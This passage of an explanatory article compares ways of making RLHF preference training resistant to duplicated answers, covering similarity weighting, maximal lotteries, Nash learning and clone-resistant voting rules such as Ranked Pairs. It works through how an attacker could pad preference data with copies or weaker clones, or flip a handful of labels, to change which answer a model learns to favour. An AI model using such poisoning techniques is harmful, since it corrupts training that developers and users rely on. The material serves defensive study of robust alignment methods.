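Berriaud and colleagues included six similar posts from independent users in their simulated feed, and the method reduced their weight too. If genuine agreement and a coordinated campaign look the same in the embedding, any protection based on similarity has to discount both.

Preference data are less exposed to this problem than a news feed, because annotators express their opinions through labels and a low weight doesn't reduce an answer's own score. Weighting mainly loses information about differences between common answers. Suppose 40 of 50 metaphors for time compare it to a river and the other ten are all different. Nearly two-thirds of all pairs then contain two river metaphors. If the river metaphors share one group's weight and each of the others is its own group, those pairs get less than 1% of the total weight in the fit.

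That may be a bad tradeoff. A language model that usually writes about rivers will mostly produce river metaphors during training too, so the reward model needs to tell good ones from bad ones. A compromise would be to weight only the comparisons between groups and fit the differences within each group separately, though none of these studies tests this.

### Trials on real preferences

As of late 2026, no one appears to have tested similarity weights on human preference data. Procaccia and colleagues used simulated annotators and a single prompt. Berriaud and colleagues used artificial points in a plane and leave a study on real data to future work. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines near-copies in real voting data, but it tests voting rules, including the Borda count, rather than weights. In that data, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the more likely the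 result was to stay the same when one was removed. Near-copies may therefore do less damage in practice than in examples built to show the effect.

Similarity weights also have little to correct in ordinary preference datasets. If a prompt has only one pair of answers, there is only one comparison to weight. Procaccia and colleagues suggest treating each combination of prompt and answer as a separate item and expect similar results to hold, but they do not prove it. This approach would also require a distance that works across prompts as well as answers. Where prompts do have many answers, a fair trial would add close paraphrases, widely spread paraphrases and flawed near-copies to separate versions of the data, with new human labels for each. The weighted fit should resist the close paraphrases, but the calculations above predict that it will work poorly against the other two.

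## Replacing average scores with a voting rule that ignores duplicates

Deduplication and similarity weights try to correct the set of answers that a reward model averages over, but a developer could instead stop averaging. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should combine annotators' preferences using rules and criteria that voting theorists have already studied. They consider one of these criteria, independence of clones, important for chatbots because two responses may often be very similar. They say the Borda count "badly violates" it.

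Several voting rules meet this criterion. The maximal lottery, which the mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced in the 1960s, is the closest to existing training methods. It gives each answer a probability instead of a score.

### A game between answers

Imagine two players who each secretly pick an answer to the same prompt. A randomly chosen annotator compares the two answers, and the player whose answer the annotator prefers wins. Write $M(x,y) = P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x)$ for the margin by which $x$ beats $y$. A maximal lottery is a way of picking answers at random, with probabilities $p$, that no opponent can beat on average:

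$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

If one answer beats each of the others head-to-head, the lottery always picks it. In the election where B's party nominated the weaker candidate B2, A would therefore have won with or without B2.

The three-answer example has no head-to-head winner, so the lottery has to mix. In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Answer $a$ beats $b$ by 28 percentage points, $b$ beats $c$ by 28, and $c$ beats $a$ by 10. The shares are therefore about 42% for $a$, 15% for $b$ and 42% for $c$. (These figures and the later ones for this example are simple arithmetic, not results from the papers.)

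If we add an exact copy of $c$, the copy and the original split the 42% in any proportion, and $a$ and $b$ keep their original shares. Adding the same copy made the reward model switch from $a$ to $b$.

Adding a visibly weaker version of an answer helps the original under the Borda count, but not under the lottery. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a broader family of lotteries that the other answers' shares stay the same if the added answer does no better than the original against any opponent.

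More generally, the definition implies that an added answer that loses on average to the existing mixture gets no share and leaves the other answers' shares unchanged. A manipulator can no longer gain by adding poor answers for the target to beat, and would have to write one that annotators like at least as much as the answers the lottery already picks.

### Training a language model to play the game

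Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this kind of game into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. They then look for the language model $\pi$ that does best against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

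The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the solution is also a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random.

Copies lose their influence because the preference model takes both answers as input, instead of giving each a score that depends on the other answers in the data. The correct prediction for $a$ against $b$ is 64% however many copies of $c$ the data contain. Munos and colleagues caution that this holds only in the ideal case. With limited data, a preference model is more accurate on the kinds of pairs that are common in its training data, so extra copies could still affect its errors.

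In practice, this method uses the same kind of penalty as RLHF to keep the language model near its starting point. The equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$$

where $\mu(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing $y$ and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Exact copies have the same exponent, so their combined share depends on their combined starting probability, not on how many there are. But the starting model now influences the result. If it wrote $a$, $b$ and $c$ equally often and $\tau$ were 0.1, the shares would be about 44%, 28% and 29%. Someone who could pad the examples that first teach the model to respond would still have a way in.

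Finding an equilibrium by training two models against each other is unstable and takes a lot of memory. Swamy, Dann and colleagues prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that one model playing against itself is enough. The model writes several answers, a preference model compares every pair, and each answer's reward is its win rate against the others.

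This reward is also an average win rate, but the opponents come from the model's current output instead of a fixed dataset. If the model writes $c$ too often, $b$ earns high rewards because it beats $c$. Once $b$ becomes common, $a$ earns high rewards, and once $a$ becomes common, $c$ does. The outputs may keep cycling among the three, so the proof covers the average of all the models from training, not the last one. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current and starting models as the opponent. In a simplified setting, they prove that the last model then converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

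### Tests on language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the experiment closest to padding. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons by simulated voters. When the only options were red and blue, 60% of the voters preferred blue, and the model learned to answer "blue" under both standard RLHF and self-play.

The researchers then added green, which every voter placed directly below red. This gave the same preferences as the election with B2, with blue as A, red as B and green as B2. The model trained with RLHF switched to red almost every time, while the one trained by self-play stayed with blue. In a separate test where the three colours formed an even cycle, RLHF produced only green, and self-play produced each colour about a third of the time.

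This is direct evidence that a weaker clone can change what a language model says after RLHF. It supports the alternative less strongly, because the self-play method looked up the voters' exact preferences in the dataset, whereas RLHF had to learn a reward model. So the experiment didn't test whether a learned preference model resists padding. The answers were also single words, and the researchers didn't try exact copies or paraphrases.

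Munos and colleagues trained a preference model for summarizing text. An AI judge preferred the summaries from their best version to those from an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. They say the test was not meant to show that either method is superior, since the two relied on different learned models. Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks, not on language.

Later work has focused on making training more reliable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play, adds a step to stabilize it, and reports tests on large language models. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that swapping the order of two answers should turn a 64% prediction into 36%, but several preference models in current use don't guarantee this. Without that guarantee, training may miss even a clear head-to-head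 winner.

### Near-copies and close contests

The theorems about copies assume that a copy does exactly as well as the original against every opponent, or at least no better. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, no matter how close the near-copy is to the original.

Suppose $x$ beats $y$ by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always picks $x$. Someone then adds $x'$, a near-copy of $x$ that beats $x$ by 50.1% to 49.9% and loses to $y$ by the same margin. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery picks each with probability one third, and $y$'s probability rises from zero to one third. A more exact copy could do the same when $x$ and $y$ are even more closely matched.

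Contests with larger margins are much safer. In the three-answer example, suppose a near-copy of $c$ ties with $c$, does one percentage point better against $a$, and one point worse against $b$. The share of $b$ rises only from 15% to 17%. The near-copy gets 40% and the original $c$ drops to zero, which hardly matters if users can't tell them apart. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also makes the shares change less abruptly. At $\tau = 0.1$, margins of 0.2 points would barely move the shares.

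### Rules that choose one answer

A developer who wants a single winner can use other rules that resist copies, but Conitzer and colleagues note that copying may still change *which* of the copies wins under such a rule. That matters if a manipulator wants a particular wording to win, such as one that mentions a product.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter property, composition consistency, that covers this case. A rule has this property if using it to choose among groups of clones, and then again to choose within the winning group, gives the same result as using it once on all the options.

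Their example has 12 voters and a pair of clones, and nine of the voters prefer one clone to the other. Single transferable vote (STV), which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, elects the less popular clone because the more popular one has only two first choices and is eliminated in the first round. The maximal lottery would give the more popular clone a 50% chance of winning and the other no chance.

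| Rule | Resists copies | Also chooses properly among copies |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No |
| STV | Yes | No |
| Schulze method, Split Cycle | Yes | No |
| Ranked Pairs, with one fixed voter breaking ties | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, accepting every winner that some voter's tie-break produces | Yes | No |
| Uncovered Set, in one of its versions | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes |

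Both single-winner rules that pass the stricter test have drawbacks. Ranked Pairs gives one voter special power, and the Uncovered Set names a single winner only when there is a head-to-head winner. Berker and colleagues therefore provide a procedure that modifies any rule that treats all candidates alike so that it passes the test. It keeps the original rule's equal treatment of voters and its ability to name one winner, but may lose other properties, such as the guarantee that extra support never hurts a candidate.

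The procedure identifies clones from complete rankings, and two candidates no longer count as clones if even one voter ranks another candidate between them. Noisy annotators would often do this. STV also needs rankings, which pairwise data don't contain, but Ranked Pairs needs only pairwise margins.

Ranked Pairs accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. In the three-answer example, it accepts $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, then skips $c$ over $a$. This ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third, and adding a copy of $c$ doesn't change that order.

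This suggests a way to change the rule while keeping the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a group of annotators rank the answers to each prompt, combining their rankings with a voting rule, and training the reward model on the combined ranking. If the rule were Ranked Pairs, every training label in the example would fit the order $a$, $b$, $c$, so adding copies of $c$ could not reverse that order. The developer would have to pay for several annotators per prompt, and the reward model would no longer learn how much the annotators disagreed.

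### False labels and small samples

None of these rules can detect whether a recorded preference is genuine. In the dataset with 100 comparisons per pair, $c$ beats $a$ by 55 to 45, so reversing six labels would put $a$ ahead by 51 to 49. Since $a$ also beats $b$, it would become the head-to-head winner, and its share would jump from 42% to 100%. Chance alone would produce the same jump in about one in seven such datasets.

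Reversing five labels in favour of $b$ would put it first in a reward model, but would raise its share of the lottery only from 15% to 18%. An attacker would need to reverse 15 labels to give $b$ 100%.

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) address this fragility by training for the worst case among all preference probabilities close to the estimated ones. This problem can be too hard to solve exactly, so they solve an approximation. In five of six summarization setups, AI judges preferred the resulting summaries to those from Munos and colleagues' method. The approach could limit the damage from a few false labels, but only if the developer allows for enough uncertainty in advance.

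Khalaf and colleagues apply a similar idea to differences between groups of voters. Using votes from the Arena leaderboard, they found that the ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that model did noticeably worse with users of some languages. Their robust version spread the weight over four models.

### Changing the rule or repairing the data

The best argument for changing the rule is that, unlike using similarity weights, it doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are similar. The table adds the lottery to the earlier comparison of the two reward models. For each reward model, it shows only the answer ranked first.

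| Added answers | Ordinary reward model | Reward model with similarity weights | Maximal lottery ($a$ / $b$ / $c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a$ | $a$ | 42% / 15% / 42% |
| Exact copy of $c$ | $b$ | $a$ | Unchanged, with $c$ and its copy sharing 42% |
| Long-winded version of $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | Unchanged |
| Flawed versions of $a$ and $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | Unchanged |

Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee for average user satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when annotators choose very consistently, the worst possible shortfall for RLHF is at least about twice that for Nash learning. The guarantee for Nash learning holds regardless of how the developer selects the pairs. No method that uses the same kind of data can have a substantially better guarantee.

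But a good worst case doesn't guarantee a good result in every case. Suppose an annotator's first choice is worth 2 points, their second 1 and their third 0, which matches the spacing of the scores in the three-answer example. Always answering $a$ averages 1.1 points, $b$ averages 1.0 and $c$ averages 0.9. The lottery averages 1.0, the same as $b$, which padding would have put first. In this example, making the result immune to padding loses users 0.1 points compared with always answering $a$, as much as the padding itself would.

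The mixture may also be unwelcome because two users with the same question could get conflicting answers. Conitzer and colleagues think this may be fairer on controversial subjects but would be hard to defend for medical advice. The shares don't represent annotators proportionally either. Equal numbers of annotators rank $b$ and $c$ first, yet $c$ gets almost three times the share of $b$.

The best argument for keeping the reward model is that a single score lets a developer filter data, choose the best of several answers and monitor quality. Scoring eight answers takes eight calculations, while comparing every pair takes 28. The weighted fit by Procaccia and colleagues also stays stable when near-copies are similar enough, while a lottery's probabilities can change abruptly in a close contest.

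When annotators mostly agree, repairing the data is probably the better choice, because there is little disagreement for someone to exploit by padding and the single score remains useful. Changing the voting rule makes more sense for contested questions with a few distinct answers and many labels for each pair. For those questions, Ranked Pairs may suit a developer better than a lottery because it produces a ranking that a reward model can learn. Most preference datasets have too few labels per prompt for either rule, so a developer would have to rely on a learned preference model. None of these studies trained such a model on padded data.
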